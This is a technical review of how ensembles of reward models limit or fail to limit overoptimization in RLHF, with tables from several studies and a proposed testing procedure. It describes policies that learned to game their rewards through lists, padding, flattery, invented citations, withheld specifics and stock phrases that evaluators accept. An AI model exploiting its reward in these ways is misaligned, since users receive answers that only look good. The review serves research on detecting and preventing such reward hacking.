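A developer whose reward model fails a test on its own can combine it with others instead of discarding it. Two studies from 2023 tested this with language models. Coste and colleagues reported that cautious ways of combining scores practically eliminated overoptimization in best-of-n sampling. Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles reduced overoptimization, but policies still learned undesirable behaviors that most or all of the members rewarded. Both studies used models that are small by today's standards. Later results mostly agree with Eisenstein and colleagues.

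### Five reward models trained on the same labels

Coste and colleagues trained five reward models from the same pretrained model, using the same comparisons and settings. They varied only the random seed, which set the scoring layer's starting values and the order of the training examples. A gold model with 7 billion parameters labelled comparisons for 46,000 prompts. In one version, the researchers flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human annotators. Most of their reward models had 44 million parameters, and the policy had 1.4 billion.

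Each of the five reward models was first optimized against alone. Under best-of-n, some overoptimized and others didn't, even though their training was nearly identical. Validation loss didn't predict which ones would, since the model with the worst loss did not overoptimize and others with better losses did. This counts against Gao and colleagues' suspicion that reward models with equal validation loss are equally robust.

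Combining the five reward models raised the gold reward at n = 12,500 by about 30% over the average for single reward models when the labels were clean, and by about 75% when a quarter of the labels were wrong. Neither the minimum nor the variance-penalized mean showed any overoptimization, but the plain mean did when the labels were noisy.

A rough calculation shows why the mean gives less protection than the minimum. Suppose each member hugely overrates a random 1% of responses, independently of the others. In a pool of 12,500, a single reward model overrates about 125 responses. About 610 are overrated by at least one of the five members, so the mean is too high for more responses than a single model's score is, though usually by only a fifth as much. The minimum is too high only if all five members overrate the same response, which would happen in about one pool in 800,000.

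The disagreement between ensemble members during reinforcement learning fits this explanation. With noisy labels, the variance of the five scores grew about 2.5 times when the policy optimized the mean, but only about 20% when it optimized the variance-penalized score. The first policy moved toward responses that some members scored much higher than others did.

Overoptimization was harder to prevent with reinforcement learning than with best-of-n. Without a KL penalty, the two cautious rules reduced it but didn't stop it. Adding a small penalty of 0.01 prevented it with no notable loss of gold reward, and still prevented it when training ran for 10,000 steps instead of 3,000. With a single reward model, preventing overoptimization took a penalty of 0.2, which lowered gold reward considerably.

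Four or five members were usually enough, and ensembles still helped when the reward models were larger. With noisy labels and members of 1.3 billion parameters, the best-of-n responses chosen by the ensemble's mean score beat those chosen by single reward models on 72% of prompts, and those chosen by its variance-penalized mean did so on 74%. With 44-million-parameter members, both figures were about 58%.

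The published sample answers are less impressive than the curves. The policy trained with a single reward model wrote long, repetitive text, but the policy trained with the variance penalty also repeated itself. When asked for an analogy for cloud computing, it said in five separate sentences that users can access data quickly. When asked about the nearest airport to Seattle, the policies trained with ensembles gave five different distances to the same airport, from 10.7 to 70 miles. A policy this small would probably invent figures with any reward model, but combining five reward models won't make it possible to check a fact that none of them can check alone.

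### Reward models that score each other's choices

Eisenstein and colleagues wanted to know where the differences between reward models come from. They pretrained five language models from scratch with different random seeds, which also gave each one a different sample of text. They then fine-tuned each model five times on the same human comparisons, producing the 25 reward models per task and size mentioned earlier. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, continuing a dialogue helpfully, and writing news summaries that are consistent with the article. For the news summaries, the reward models learned from labelled examples of logical entailment instead of comparisons.

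In their cross-scoring test, one reward model picks the best of n responses, and then three groups score its choice:

- the reward model that made the choice
- the four others that share its pretraining run
- the twenty from other pretraining runs

If the choice is better than average only because of one model's private error, the others won't give it a high score. These are the average scores for summarization with reward models of 3 billion parameters:

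| n | The model that chose | Same pretraining run | Other pretraining runs | Share of the gain that other runs confirm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.673 | 0.673 | 0.673 | – |
| 4 | 1.780 | 1.663 | 1.513 | 76% |
| 16 | 2.449 | 2.256 | 2.023 | 76% |
| 64 | 2.881 | 2.631 | 2.349 | 76% |

At n = 64, the gain is 2.21 points when scored by the reward model that made the choices. It is 0.25 points lower when scored by models from the same pretraining run, and a further 0.28 points lower when scored by models from other pretraining runs. Slightly more than half of the error that this test can detect therefore comes from pretraining. An ensemble whose members all come from one pretraining run can't average out that part, because all its members share it.

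Larger reward models didn't solve the problem. Across the three sizes, on summarization and dialogue, models from other pretraining runs showed 74% to 81% of the gain at the largest n, with no steady trend by size, compared with 89% to 94% for models from the same run.

The constant 76% in the table is what one would expect from normally distributed scores, as in the regressional Goodhart case described earlier. Best-of-64 reaches only about 3.2 nats, and the reward models had not started to break down at that distance.

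However, cross-scoring cannot distinguish real improvement from errors that all 25 models share. Both would count toward the 76% that the other models' scores confirm, and only a gold reward with different errors can separate them.

### Ensembles from different pretraining runs

Eisenstein and colleagues then built ensembles of five reward models. The members of a fine-tuning ensemble share one pretraining run, while each member of a pretraining ensemble comes from a different run. The table shows how often the best-of-n response beat a response from the unoptimized policy when the ensemble's score was the mean of its members' scores. The gold reward came from a larger reward model trained on the same human comparisons.

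| Task | Members' size | Single model | Fine-tuning ensemble | Pretraining ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarization, n = 64 | 220 million | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
| | 770 million | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| | 3 billion | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Dialogue, n = 32 | 220 million | 72.7% | 74.1% | 75.2% |
| | 770 million | 75.9% | 77.6% | 79.2% |
| | 3 billion | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

Both kinds of ensemble beat single models throughout the table, and the pretraining ensembles did best. The aggregation rule mattered less. For the largest pretraining ensemble on summarization, win rates ranged from 88.3% with the minimum to 90.0% with the mean. On that task, cautious rules such as the minimum were slightly ahead only when the ensemble members were smaller models.

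Reinforcement learning showed the limits of the ensembles more clearly, because it moved the policy much further. For each strength of KL penalty, the researchers trained a separate policy until it had roughly stopped changing. These are the gold rewards for summarization, again using the mean:

| Members' size | KL penalty | Single model | Fine-tuning ensemble | Pretraining ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
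| 220 million | 0.1 | −0.40 | −0.39 | −0.37 |
| | 0.03 | −0.46 | −0.46 | −0.34 |
| | 0.01 | −1.78 | −1.31 | −0.82 |
| 770 million | 0.1 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| | 0.03 | 1.51 | 1.66 | 1.85 |
| | 0.01 | 1.43 | 1.56 | 2.04 |
| 3 billion | 0.1 | 0.79 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
| | 0.03 | 1.59 | 2.09 | 2.00 |
| | 0.01 | 1.73 | 2.36 | 2.37 |

With the smallest reward models, weakening the penalty from 0.03 to 0.01 reduced gold reward for single models and both kinds of ensemble, though it fell less for the pretraining ensemble. With 770 million parameters, gold reward fell for single models and the fine-tuning ensemble but kept rising for the pretraining ensemble. With 3 billion parameters, it kept rising for all three, and the two kinds of ensemble did about equally well.

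PaLM 2, a prompted language model without access to the human comparisons used to train the reward models, also judged the same policies for the largest reward models. It too gave higher win rates to policies optimized against ensembles than to those optimized against single models. But its win rates for policies trained with reinforcement learning fell as KL distance grew, even where the fine-tuned gold model had shown little or no decline.

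### Habits that the ensembles kept

The researchers compared the trained policies' text with the original policy's text and with the human comparisons to find out what the ensembles had missed. With reward models of 770 million parameters, they found five large changes. They then measured how often each change appeared when a policy was trained against each reward model alone, and when it was trained against the mean of all five reward models, which came from different pretraining runs.

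| Task | Habit | What happened under the ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | Answers in list format | Rose from about 8% in the human comparisons to about 50% |
| Reddit summaries | Longer text | Length roughly doubled |
| Reddit summaries | Copying from the post | The longest copied passage roughly doubled |
| News summaries | Shorter text | Length fell quickly |
| News summaries | Fewer specifics | The share of numbers fell quickly |

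The lists are the most surprising case, because annotators seem to have had no preference for them. Lists made up about 8% of both the chosen and the rejected answers. Annotators did favour slightly longer summaries and slightly more copying, and training exaggerated both preferences far beyond anything in the data.

Ensembles brought only small gains on news summarization, and it made little difference whether their members came from different pretraining runs. The easiest way to avoid factual errors in a summary is to include less information, and every reward model in the ensembles rewarded this.

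Eisenstein and colleagues describe these as cases in which all the members agree, but their figures for lists are less clear-cut. The use of lists reached about 50% in the policies trained on three of the five individual members, and in the policy trained on the ensemble. Three members favoring lists is enough to tilt the mean score toward them. Using the minimum score might have limited the use of lists if the other two members scored them lower, but the researchers didn't report this comparison.

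One possible explanation for the failure is the way ensembles estimate uncertainty. Members disagree about responses that the training data doesn't clearly settle. Far from that data, they may all extend the same rule, so their scores agree even though no training data supports them, and a penalty for disagreement can't correct the error.

### Why the conclusions differ

The labels probably matter most. In Coste and colleagues' experiment, the labels came from the gold model, and the researchers flipped some of them at random. Random flips don't teach a consistent rule such as "longer is better", so the errors they cause depend largely on how each ensemble member happens to fit the noise. Human annotators make random mistakes too, but they also make consistent ones, which every member can learn.

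The choice of gold reward has a similar effect, because a test can't detect errors that the gold reward shares with the members. In the first experiment, all the members' labels came from the gold model. With an independent judge, such as the one Eisenstein and colleagues used, the researchers might also have found errors that remained in the ensemble.

The way the ensemble members differed can't explain why the first experiment's results were more optimistic. Its members shared a pretrained model, and ensembles of that kind were the weaker ones in the second experiment. Their success in the first experiment suggests that most of the errors there were specific to individual members.

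It is harder to say which experiment optimized its policies further. Coste and colleagues went much further with best-of-n, using up to 12,500 responses instead of 64. Eisenstein and colleagues trained each reinforcement learning policy for 20,000 steps, compared with 3,000 in most of Coste and colleagues' runs, but the two experiments used different step sizes and reward scales. Eisenstein and colleagues object that Coste and colleagues took the reward at each KL distance from a single training run, when longer training might have found a policy with a higher reward at the same distance.

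The KL distances in the two papers may not be comparable either. Coste and colleagues estimated KL distance as the average of L²/2, where L is the difference in log probability between the trained policy and the original one. This estimate is accurate only when L is small. If they applied it to whole responses, and L is roughly normal with mean K and variance 2K as assumed earlier, the estimate is K + K²/2 instead of K. A reported 150 nats, where they cut off most of their graphs, would then correspond to a true distance of about 16 nats.

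The measurements conflict less than the two summaries do. In both experiments, ensembles beat single reward models, but some ensembles still overoptimized when the KL penalty was weak or absent.

### Which solo failures an ensemble repaired

Testing each member alone would have found failures in both experiments. In the first, some of the five reward models failed and others passed, as one would expect if their errors were not shared, and the minimum of their scores did not fail. In the second, policies trained on single members developed the same habits as the policy trained on all of them. A developer who saw only one member's result could not have told whether the other members shared its errors.

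Whether an error is private to one reward model also depends on the other members of the ensemble. In the summarization experiments with 770-million-parameter reward models, single models were overoptimized at the weakest penalty, and gold reward fell. Adding four models from the same pretraining run raised gold reward but did not prevent the decline, while adding four from other runs to the same original model did.

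Monteiro Paes and colleagues state the same point as a theorem. Suppose the ensemble's reward models are independent draws from one training process, and a policy is optimized perfectly for their mean under a KL penalty. As the number of models grows, the policy's gold reward approaches that of a policy optimized for the average reward model the process produces. If this average equals the gold reward, the policy ends up as good as one trained on the gold reward, but if it is biased, adding models only brings the policy closer to the biased result.

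The remaining difference shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n members, so going from 5 to 20 halves it. But the constant multiplying 1/√n can be very large when the penalty β is weak. In the worst case it is exp(2M/β)/β, where M is the largest reward in absolute value. With M = 3, that is about 400 at β = 1 and about 330,000 at β = 0.5. The theorem explains why shared errors survive, but a developer can't use it to decide how many members to train.

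### Later ensembles

Later experiments varied what the members had in common. At one extreme, the members share their labels and are merged into a single model by averaging their parameters, a method called WARM. *Alignment Tampering* tested a WARM model and other reward models trained on preferences that favoured responses mentioning "AI". The WARM model preferred the biased responses 96.8% of the time, more than any other model trained on those preferences. Four reward models trained elsewhere preferred them 13–30% of the time.

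An ensemble that included the outside models could still have amplified the bias. During best-of-n sampling, all four outside models gave higher average scores to the biased responses, because the policy had written those responses better.

Fu and Xue (2026), in *UMM-RM*, tried to get the benefits of an ensemble from one model. They copied parts of a language model into eight "experts", one always active and seven that a router chose among, and trained them on human preferences. They then averaged the experts back into a model of the original size. For comparison, they built ensembles of four ordinary reward models with different seeds, all with 1.1 billion parameters. GPT-4.1 nano compared answers from the resulting policies:

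| Opponent | Merged model wins | Tie | Merged model loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 36.4% | 42.3% | 21.3% |
| Ensemble, mean | 22.0% | 60.4% | 17.6% |
| Ensemble, minimum | 28.3% | 60.2% | 11.5% |
| Ensemble, variance-penalized mean | 23.9% | 62.4% | 13.7% |

These results are for the version that activated six of the seven routed experts at a time. A version that activated four lost to the mean ensemble more often than it won, 17.1% to 11.8%. The merged model's clearest advantage was speed, since it scored responses as fast as a single reward model and the ensemble took four times as long.

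Gold reward under the merged model still fell after its peak, but it stayed much higher than with a single reward model. The experts started as identical copies and were trained on the same labels, so averaging them can't be expected to remove a bias they all learned from those labels. Fu and Xue warn that ensembles and averaged models stay vulnerable to shared biases. Their gold model was trained on the same preferences, so it could easily have missed such a bias.

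Giving each ensemble member different data helped less than one might expect. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of collecting comparisons, training a reward model and training a policy. Policies trained on the first reward model overoptimized badly, and their gold reward fell below zero beyond about 200 nats. The researchers then tried combining the earlier reward models with the latest one.

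With reward models of 70 million parameters, the mean score of the models from all four rounds was not significantly better than the newest model's score alone. Training one new reward model on the comparisons from every round worked better than both. With 160 million parameters, the ensembles using the mean and the minimum score improved a lot and came close to the single model trained on all the comparisons. Including overoptimized models in an ensemble therefore did no serious harm, but it helped less than training a new model on their data.

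Ensemble members from different model families should have less in common. Afrin and Shihab tested every combination of five existing reward models on grade-school mathematics, using them to choose among 32 answers from a small policy. The mean of all five picked a correct answer on 10.0% of the test prompts, against 7.5% for the best single model, a difference that could be due to chance. It beat the average single model by 2.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8. No other aggregation rule was clearly better than the mean. At least one of the 32 answers was correct on 37% of the prompts, so every ensemble failed to pick a correct answer on most of the prompts that had one.

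Compared with single models, the ensemble clearly reduced how much the winning answers' scores overstated their quality, but it did less to improve the answers themselves. A smaller gap between proxy and gold reward therefore doesn't prove that the answers are much better.

In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) optimized much harder against an ensemble of models from different families. They trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on the same kind of mathematics problems, but its answers were judged by prompted language models instead of trained reward models. The reward was the log probability that an evaluator would answer "Yes" when asked whether the solution was correct. The true answers, which the policy never saw, served as the gold reward.

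When the policy acted as its own evaluator, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, but in a much longer run it collapsed while the reward kept rising. The policy had learned to repeat its final answer and call it the only logical conclusion. The researchers then averaged the log probabilities from the policy and three other evaluators, one each from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families.

A single low probability pulls this average down sharply. If three evaluators give "Yes" a 99% probability and the fourth gives it 1%, the result is equivalent to a probability of only 31%. Accuracy still collapsed late in training, as it had with one evaluator. The policy had again found stock phrases that most of the evaluators accepted.

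Testing each evaluator alone in shorter runs would have given only a partial warning. In their earlier tests of single evaluators, Rentschler and Roberts report a decline after the peak for SmolLM and Gemma, but not for Llama or Mistral. Gemma wasn't in the ensemble. Showing a single evaluator the correct answer on 1% of the training prompts worked better than adding three evaluators, and accuracy fell only slightly over the same long run.

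## Can an ensemble's weakness be predicted from tests of its members?

Testing each member separately isn't enough to predict an ensemble's weakness. That weakness depends on how large the members' errors are and how often the members make the same error on the same response, and separate tests measure only the size. A tester who scores the same pool of responses with every member, and keeps the individual scores, can also estimate how often the members share errors. But that estimate holds only for responses like those in the pool, and a policy trained on the combined score may write very different ones.

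### The error that averaging leaves

Suppose an ensemble has J members. Each member's score is the true quality of the response plus an error with variance s², and the errors of two members have an average correlation of ρ. The error of the mean score then has variance

v = s² · (1/J + ρ · (J − 1)/J)

This comes from adding J variances of s² and J(J − 1) covariances of ρs², then dividing by J². The variance v is s²/J if the errors are uncorrelated and s² if they are identical, in which case extra members don't reduce it. As J grows, v approaches ρs², the variance of the shared error.

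Dividing s² by v gives the effective number of members, J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ). An ensemble of that many members with uncorrelated errors would have the same error variance.

Afrin and Shihab use v to limit how far best-of-n can inflate an ensemble's score. The overstatement of a response is its combined score minus its true quality. If the errors have no heavier tails than a normal distribution, the expected overstatement of the selected response is at most √(2v · log n). The reason is that its error can't exceed the largest of the n errors, and for any positive number t

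E[largest error] ≤ (1/t) · log(n · exp(t²v/2)) = (log n)/t + tv/2

Choosing t = √(2 · log n / v) minimizes the right-hand side and gives the limit. If the errors aren't normally distributed, v may have to be larger than their variance.

The table applies this to best-of-32 with four members and s = 1. The last two columns assume that true quality and the errors are independent and normally distributed, and that quality also has a variance of 1.

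| Score used | ρ | v | Effective members | Limit on overstatement | Expected overstatement | Expected gain in quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One member | – | 1 | 1 | 2.63 | 1.46 | 1.46 |
| Mean of four | 0 | 0.25 | 4 | 1.32 | 0.46 | 1.85 |
| Mean of four | 0.5 | 0.625 | 1.6 | 2.08 | 1.01 | 1.62 |
| Mean of four | 0.9 | 0.925 | 1.1 | 2.53 | 1.38 | 1.49 |

Testing any member alone gives the numbers in the top row, whichever of the three ensembles it belongs to. But the ensemble cuts the expected overstatement by two thirds if its members' errors are uncorrelated, and by only 6% if their correlation ρ is 0.9. The limit is loose, since the average overstatement never exceeded 56% of it in Afrin and Shihab's simulations, which covered 120 settings with up to eight members.

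Choosing members by their solo results can make an ensemble worse. Suppose a developer replaces the four members in the ρ = 0.5 row with four better ones, each with an error variance of 0.8 instead of 1. If the new models' errors are more strongly correlated, with ρ = 0.8, the mean's error variance rises from 0.625 to 0.8 × (0.25 + 0.6) = 0.68.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues' theorem on large ensembles, described in the previous section, also depends on the error that members share. For a good result, the theorem requires unbiased members. Testing one member alone can't show whether this holds, because an error could come from that member's training run or from something common to every run. Monteiro Paes and colleagues didn't run experiments with ensembles.

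### Estimating the overlap from a shared pool

The variance of the members' scores for a single response measures how much they disagree about it. The tester first has to subtract each member's average score for the prompt, to remove the arbitrary constants in Bradley–Terry scores. After that, a simple identity, which follows from Afrin and Shihab's analysis, holds over the pool:

error variance of the mean = average error variance of the members − average disagreement

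The average disagreement in the three ensembles above is 0.75, 0.375 and 0.075, and subtracting each from 1 gives the values of v in the table. The identity also holds if some members are more accurate than others. Because disagreement can't be negative, the error variance of the ensemble's mean is never higher than the average error variance of its members. The members' individual test results guarantee only this upper limit on the mean's error variance.

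So if the tester has already run best-of-n tests on a shared pool, estimating v takes no new responses or scores. It does require a gold reward, which is needed to compute the members' error variances. Afrin and Shihab prove that the members' scores are never enough by themselves. If h is any quantity that varies between responses and averages zero over the pool, then raising the true quality of each response by h and lowering every member's error by h would not change any of the scores.

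For example, if three members all give a response a 3, their scores are the same whether it is really worth 3 or −1.5. A gold reward can distinguish these cases only if it doesn't share the members' error.

Experiments have also found disagreement among members to be a weak guide to error. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) trained ensembles to judge summaries. All the members started from the same pretrained model, but each had its own randomly initialized final layer and, in most ensembles, trained on its own random half of the comparisons. Gleave and Irving measured error against a reward model trained on all the human data, which they treated as the truth. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was at most 0.36 and rose only modestly with more members or larger ones. Having people label the comparisons on which the members disagreed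 most worked no better than having them label random ones. Gleave and Irving suspect that the members were too similar because they came from one pretrained model.

Bukharin and colleagues measured how disagreement between two reward models trained with different seeds correlates with gold reward. The correlation was −0.05 on ordinary responses and −0.70 on responses from their adversarial attack. They conclude that extreme disagreement is a warning sign but that penalizing disagreement throughout training may mostly add noise. The −0.70 probably overstates how useful disagreement is, because the attack was designed to find responses that the second model scored very low.

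### Measurements on real ensembles

Afrin and Shihab measured the effective number of members in an ensemble of four existing reward models, two based on DeBERTa and one each on Gemma and Mistral. Two small policies generated the responses, and a Llama-based reward model outside the ensemble supplied the gold reward. The table compares the ensemble with one of its DeBERTa members under best-of-32 selection. The shortfall is the difference in gold reward between the best of the 32 responses and the one selected.

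| Policy | Effective members | Overstatement, one member | Overstatement, four members | Shortfall, one member | Shortfall, four members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 | 1.56 | 1.19 | 0.80 | 1.80 | 1.62 |
| Qwen-0.5B | 1.49 | 1.27 | 0.69 | 1.72 | 1.45 |

Four reward models were thus equivalent to about one and a half independent ones. Overstatement fell by 33% and 46%, but the shortfall fell by only 10% and 16%. The calculated example shows the same pattern, with overstatement falling by 68% and the gain in quality rising by 26% when errors are uncorrelated.

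The figure of one and a half may be too low or too high. Noise in the learned gold reward would lower it, and a bias that the gold reward shares with the ensemble's members would raise it. The comparison is also between just one model and one ensemble, so some of the difference may come from which models were chosen.

The audit on grade-school mathematics described in the previous section avoided this problem by testing all 31 combinations of five reward models. The mean of all five selected slightly more correct answers than single members did on average, and it lowered overstatement by 0.107 (95% interval 0.080 to 0.139). Every other aggregation rule overstated quality more than the mean did, except weighting the members by the covariances of their errors.

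Afrin and Shihab tried to calculate a guaranteed limit on the overstatement, but with so few pairs of answers the result was no use. In all 855 settings, the limit was the largest error that the scoring scale allows. The audit covered one task and one policy, which solved only 3% of the problems, so its results may not hold for a capable policy.

No study appears to have directly correlated how exploitable reward models are in solo tests with how exploitable ensembles of them are. The audit of 31 combinations comes close, but it reports averages for each ensemble size and doesn't relate each ensemble's result to its members' solo results. A convincing study would need dozens of reward models, because ensembles drawn from the same five share many members and their results aren't independent.

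### How similar are the errors of different models?

The best measurements come from language models that answer questions or judge responses. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each of the 1,000 examples, and the majority label counted as correct. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to only 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 examples, whereas fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent.

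Kohli repeated the test on 1,000 pairs of responses from RewardBench, a task closer to what a reward model does. The correlation was 0.44 and the effective number was 2.0. The majority vote was right on 92.7% of pairs, and the best single model was right on 95.5%.

Using models from different developers helped little. In the sentence test, the average correlation was about 0.44 for two models from the same developer and 0.39 for two from different developers. The three most similar pairs each combined models from different developers. The most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Keeping only the best model from each developer lowered the effective number to 1.9, because the best models tended to fail on the same hard examples.

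*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in a much larger set of models. On one leaderboard, 71 models answered about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same developer agreed more often on wrong answers, but so did pairs of accurate models from different developers. The earlier example, in which better members produce a worse ensemble, is therefore a realistic concern.

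Reward models might differ more than these models do. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian (2025) had ten open reward models score every possible one-token response to a set of prompts about values. Models trained for similar purposes gave substantially different scores, but the models also tended to overvalue frequent tokens. Averaging scores in an ensemble reduces the differences but leaves this shared fault in place.

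None of these studies measured errors after optimization. If two reward models have a correlation of 0.4 on ordinary responses, their errors on a trained policy's responses could be much more or much less alike.

### When every member is wrong at once

For an ensemble that takes the mean of its members' scores, testing single members and pairs is enough to predict the error variance of larger ensembles. The formula for v can be rewritten as ρs² + (1 − ρ)s²/J, which is linear in 1/J, so the values at J = 1 and J = 2 determine the rest. If single members have an error variance of 1 and pairs have 0.75 on average, then four members will have 0.625 on average, and no ensemble of such members will get below 0.5.

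The minimum doesn't follow this rule, because it overrates a response only when every member does. Suppose three reward models each overrate 10% of responses, and any two of them both overrate 1%, exactly as if their errors were independent. This is compatible with very different ensembles:

| Ensemble | Overrated by each member | Overrated by each pair | Overrated by all three |
|---|---|---|---|
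| If two members fail, the third always does too | 10% | 1% | 1% |
| If two members fail, the third never does | 10% | 1% | 0% |

Testing each member alone, or every pair of members, gives the same results for both ensembles. But in a pool of 1,000 responses, the minimum score is too high for about ten responses with the first ensemble and for none with the second. With the first ensemble, best-of-1,000 would probably select one of those ten.

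*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves that when answers are either right or wrong, the pairwise correlations between three or more models don't determine how often all of them fail together. Chen then compared the actual and predicted rates of joint failure for 67 models on 330 competition mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 5.2% of the problems, while a standard statistical model fitted to every pairwise correlation predicted 2.3%. The 5.2% comes from only 17 problems, so the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%. Mistakes in the answer key could also account for part of the gap, since a wrong key makes every model appear to fail.

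Chen's models gave answers rather than reward scores, but the result should also apply to an ensemble that uses its members' minimum score. A tester has to count the responses that all members overrate, because they can't calculate that number from counts for smaller groups of members.

The choice between the mean and the minimum doesn't have to be all or nothing. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) shows that the mean, the minimum and the penalized mean are all versions of one cautious score. Imagine an adversary who can reweight the members to make a response look as bad as possible but pays a price τ for every nat by which the weights depart from equality. The resulting score is

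R_τ = −τ · log((1/J) Σⱼ exp(−Rⱼ/τ))

If the penalty τ for unequal weights is extremely high, the adversary leaves the weights equal and the result is the mean. If τ is zero, the adversary puts all the weight on the lowest score and the result is the minimum. In between, for normally distributed scores, the result is the variance-penalized mean, mean − variance/(2τ).

For the scores 3, 3 and −1 from the earlier example, τ = 1 gives about 0.06, between the mean of 1.7 and the minimum of −1. If all three scores are 3, the result is 3 for every τ, so changing τ can't correct an error that all members make equally.

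### Do exploits transfer between members?

If exploits found against one reward model rarely worked on others, an ensemble would be safe even if every member failed when tested alone. Bukharin and colleagues' attacks on three large reward models seem to support that premise. They report that attacks on Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B transferred weakly and that attacks did not transfer between the two Nemotron reward models.

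However, their search strongly favours exploits that don't transfer. The attacker's reward penalizes high scores from a second reward model so heavily that a response that both models score too highly counts as a failure. The researchers then kept only responses whose scores from the two models differed by an unusually large amount.

The attacks on Skywork and on the 340-billion-parameter Nemotron model used the 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model as the second model, so the lack of transfer from the larger Nemotron model to the smaller one is partly a product of the method. The opposite direction is more informative, because the attack on the 70-billion-parameter model used a different, internal model as the second model. But if that internal model resembled the 340-billion-parameter model, the search would have screened out exploits that worked on both Nemotron models.

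The results show that large reward models have individual weaknesses that an ensemble could correct, but they give little evidence of how many weaknesses the models share. A fairer test would replace the second reward model with a gold reward, so that the attacker gets the same reward for a bad response whether every reward model overrates it or only the target does. Testing whether the gibberish attacks described earlier transfer to other reward models would also avoid this problem, because those attacks work without a second reward model.

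### Exploits that appear only under the combined score

Even a fair test of transfer starts from the exploits that solo searches find, and training on a combined score can favour different ones. In this made-up example, five habits add nothing to the quality of an answer, and the table shows how many extra points each member gives for them:

| Habit | Member A | Member B | Member C | Mean | Minimum |
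|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulleted lists | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1.7 | 0 |
| Flattery | 0 | 5 | 0 | 1.7 | 0 |
| Invented citations | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1.7 | 0 |
| Padding | 4 | 4 | 0 | 2.7 | 0 |
| Overconfident tone | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Suppose first that each answer has room for only one habit. Optimizing against A alone produces lists, against B alone flattery, and against C alone invented citations. The other two members give no reward for any of these exploits, so using them to score it makes the ensemble look safe. But a policy trained on the mean score will learn padding, and one trained on the minimum will learn an overconfident tone. The solo runs don't find either habit because each member rewards its own exploit more.

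Now suppose that an answer can have several habits and that the points add up. An answer with lists, flattery and invented citations gets 5 extra points from every member, so the mean and the minimum are both 5. Even taking the minimum fails to remove the extra points, although no two members share an error on any one of these habits. Solo runs wouldn't produce this combination, since A gives nothing for flattery or citations. It would also be rare in the reference policy's responses, so a correlation measured on them would reveal little of the problem. Real reward models won't add up points this neatly, and some may penalize a habit that another rewards, which would make such combinations harder to find.

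Afrin and Shihab's limit has the same weakness. It still holds if a search uses earlier scores to choose new candidates, but only if the errors remain as small and as light-tailed as before, whatever the search has found. They say the limit doesn't cover policy training in which this condition can fail.

The one direct example of a policy defeating an ensemble of different model families is Rentschler and Roberts' long training run, described in the previous section. The policy learned stock phrases that most of its four evaluators accepted. The researchers link such phrases to acquiescence bias, a tendency to answer "yes" when asked to confirm something. Models from different families could easily share this bias. The ensemble's reward rose more smoothly than a single evaluator's, so the reward curve alone would have looked reassuring. The researchers didn't check whether training against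 each of the other three evaluators alone would have produced the same phrases.

Whether training finds an exploit also depends on how often the policy writes it early on. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) tries to predict this before training. Across 33 main runs of 300 steps, it compares how exposed the judge was to each type of wrong answer before training with how much the policy later exploited it. In one check, the judge accepted every answer that wasn't in the required box, and exploitation began at step 150, after about 300 accepted examples. Another policy trained against such a judge wrote only five answers of the relevant type in 76,800 tries and never learned the exploit.

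These runs used a single judge as the only source of reward. The same approach could work for an ensemble if the tester measured exposure to the combined score. An aggregation rule might stop a habit from spreading by rejecting most early examples of it, even if some members reward it.

### Testing the ensemble itself

A test for ensemble use can reuse the shared pool and then adds searches against the combined score:

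1. Score the pool with every candidate member and with a gold reward from outside the ensemble.
2. Calculate the mean's error variance, and count the responses that all members overrate.
3. Take the exploits from each member's solo test and score them with the other members.
4. Add members one at a time, and record the overstatement and gold reward of the best-of-n response at each size.
5. Run best-of-n, a short reinforcement learning run and an adversarial search against the combined score, using the aggregation rule planned for training.

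In step 3, a failure is more informative than a pass. An exploit that most members score highly will probably get a high mean score too. If no exploit transfers, the members may still share weaknesses that the solo searches missed, because nothing in those searches favored shared weaknesses.

The order in which members are added in step 4 affects the results, because the first addition usually helps most. Averaging over every combination of a given size removes this effect. Five members have 31 combinations and ten have 1,023, but once every member has scored the pool, testing each combination takes only arithmetic. If the overstatement stops falling after two or three members, adding more models of the same kind won't help much. In Kohli's tests, groups of five judges averaged 1.96 effective members, compared with 2.18 for all nine.

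Monteiro Paes and colleagues suggest using pools in a similar way to choose a reward model without training a policy. Their covariance formula uses the proxy and gold scores of the reference policy's responses to predict how much ideal training with a given KL penalty would increase the gold reward. The prediction works just as well with a combined score. In their experiments, the related estimate of the gain in proxy reward typically settled with fewer than 1,000 responses per prompt, though more were needed when the penalty was weak. Like any calculation on a pool, it can't include responses that the reference policy never generates.

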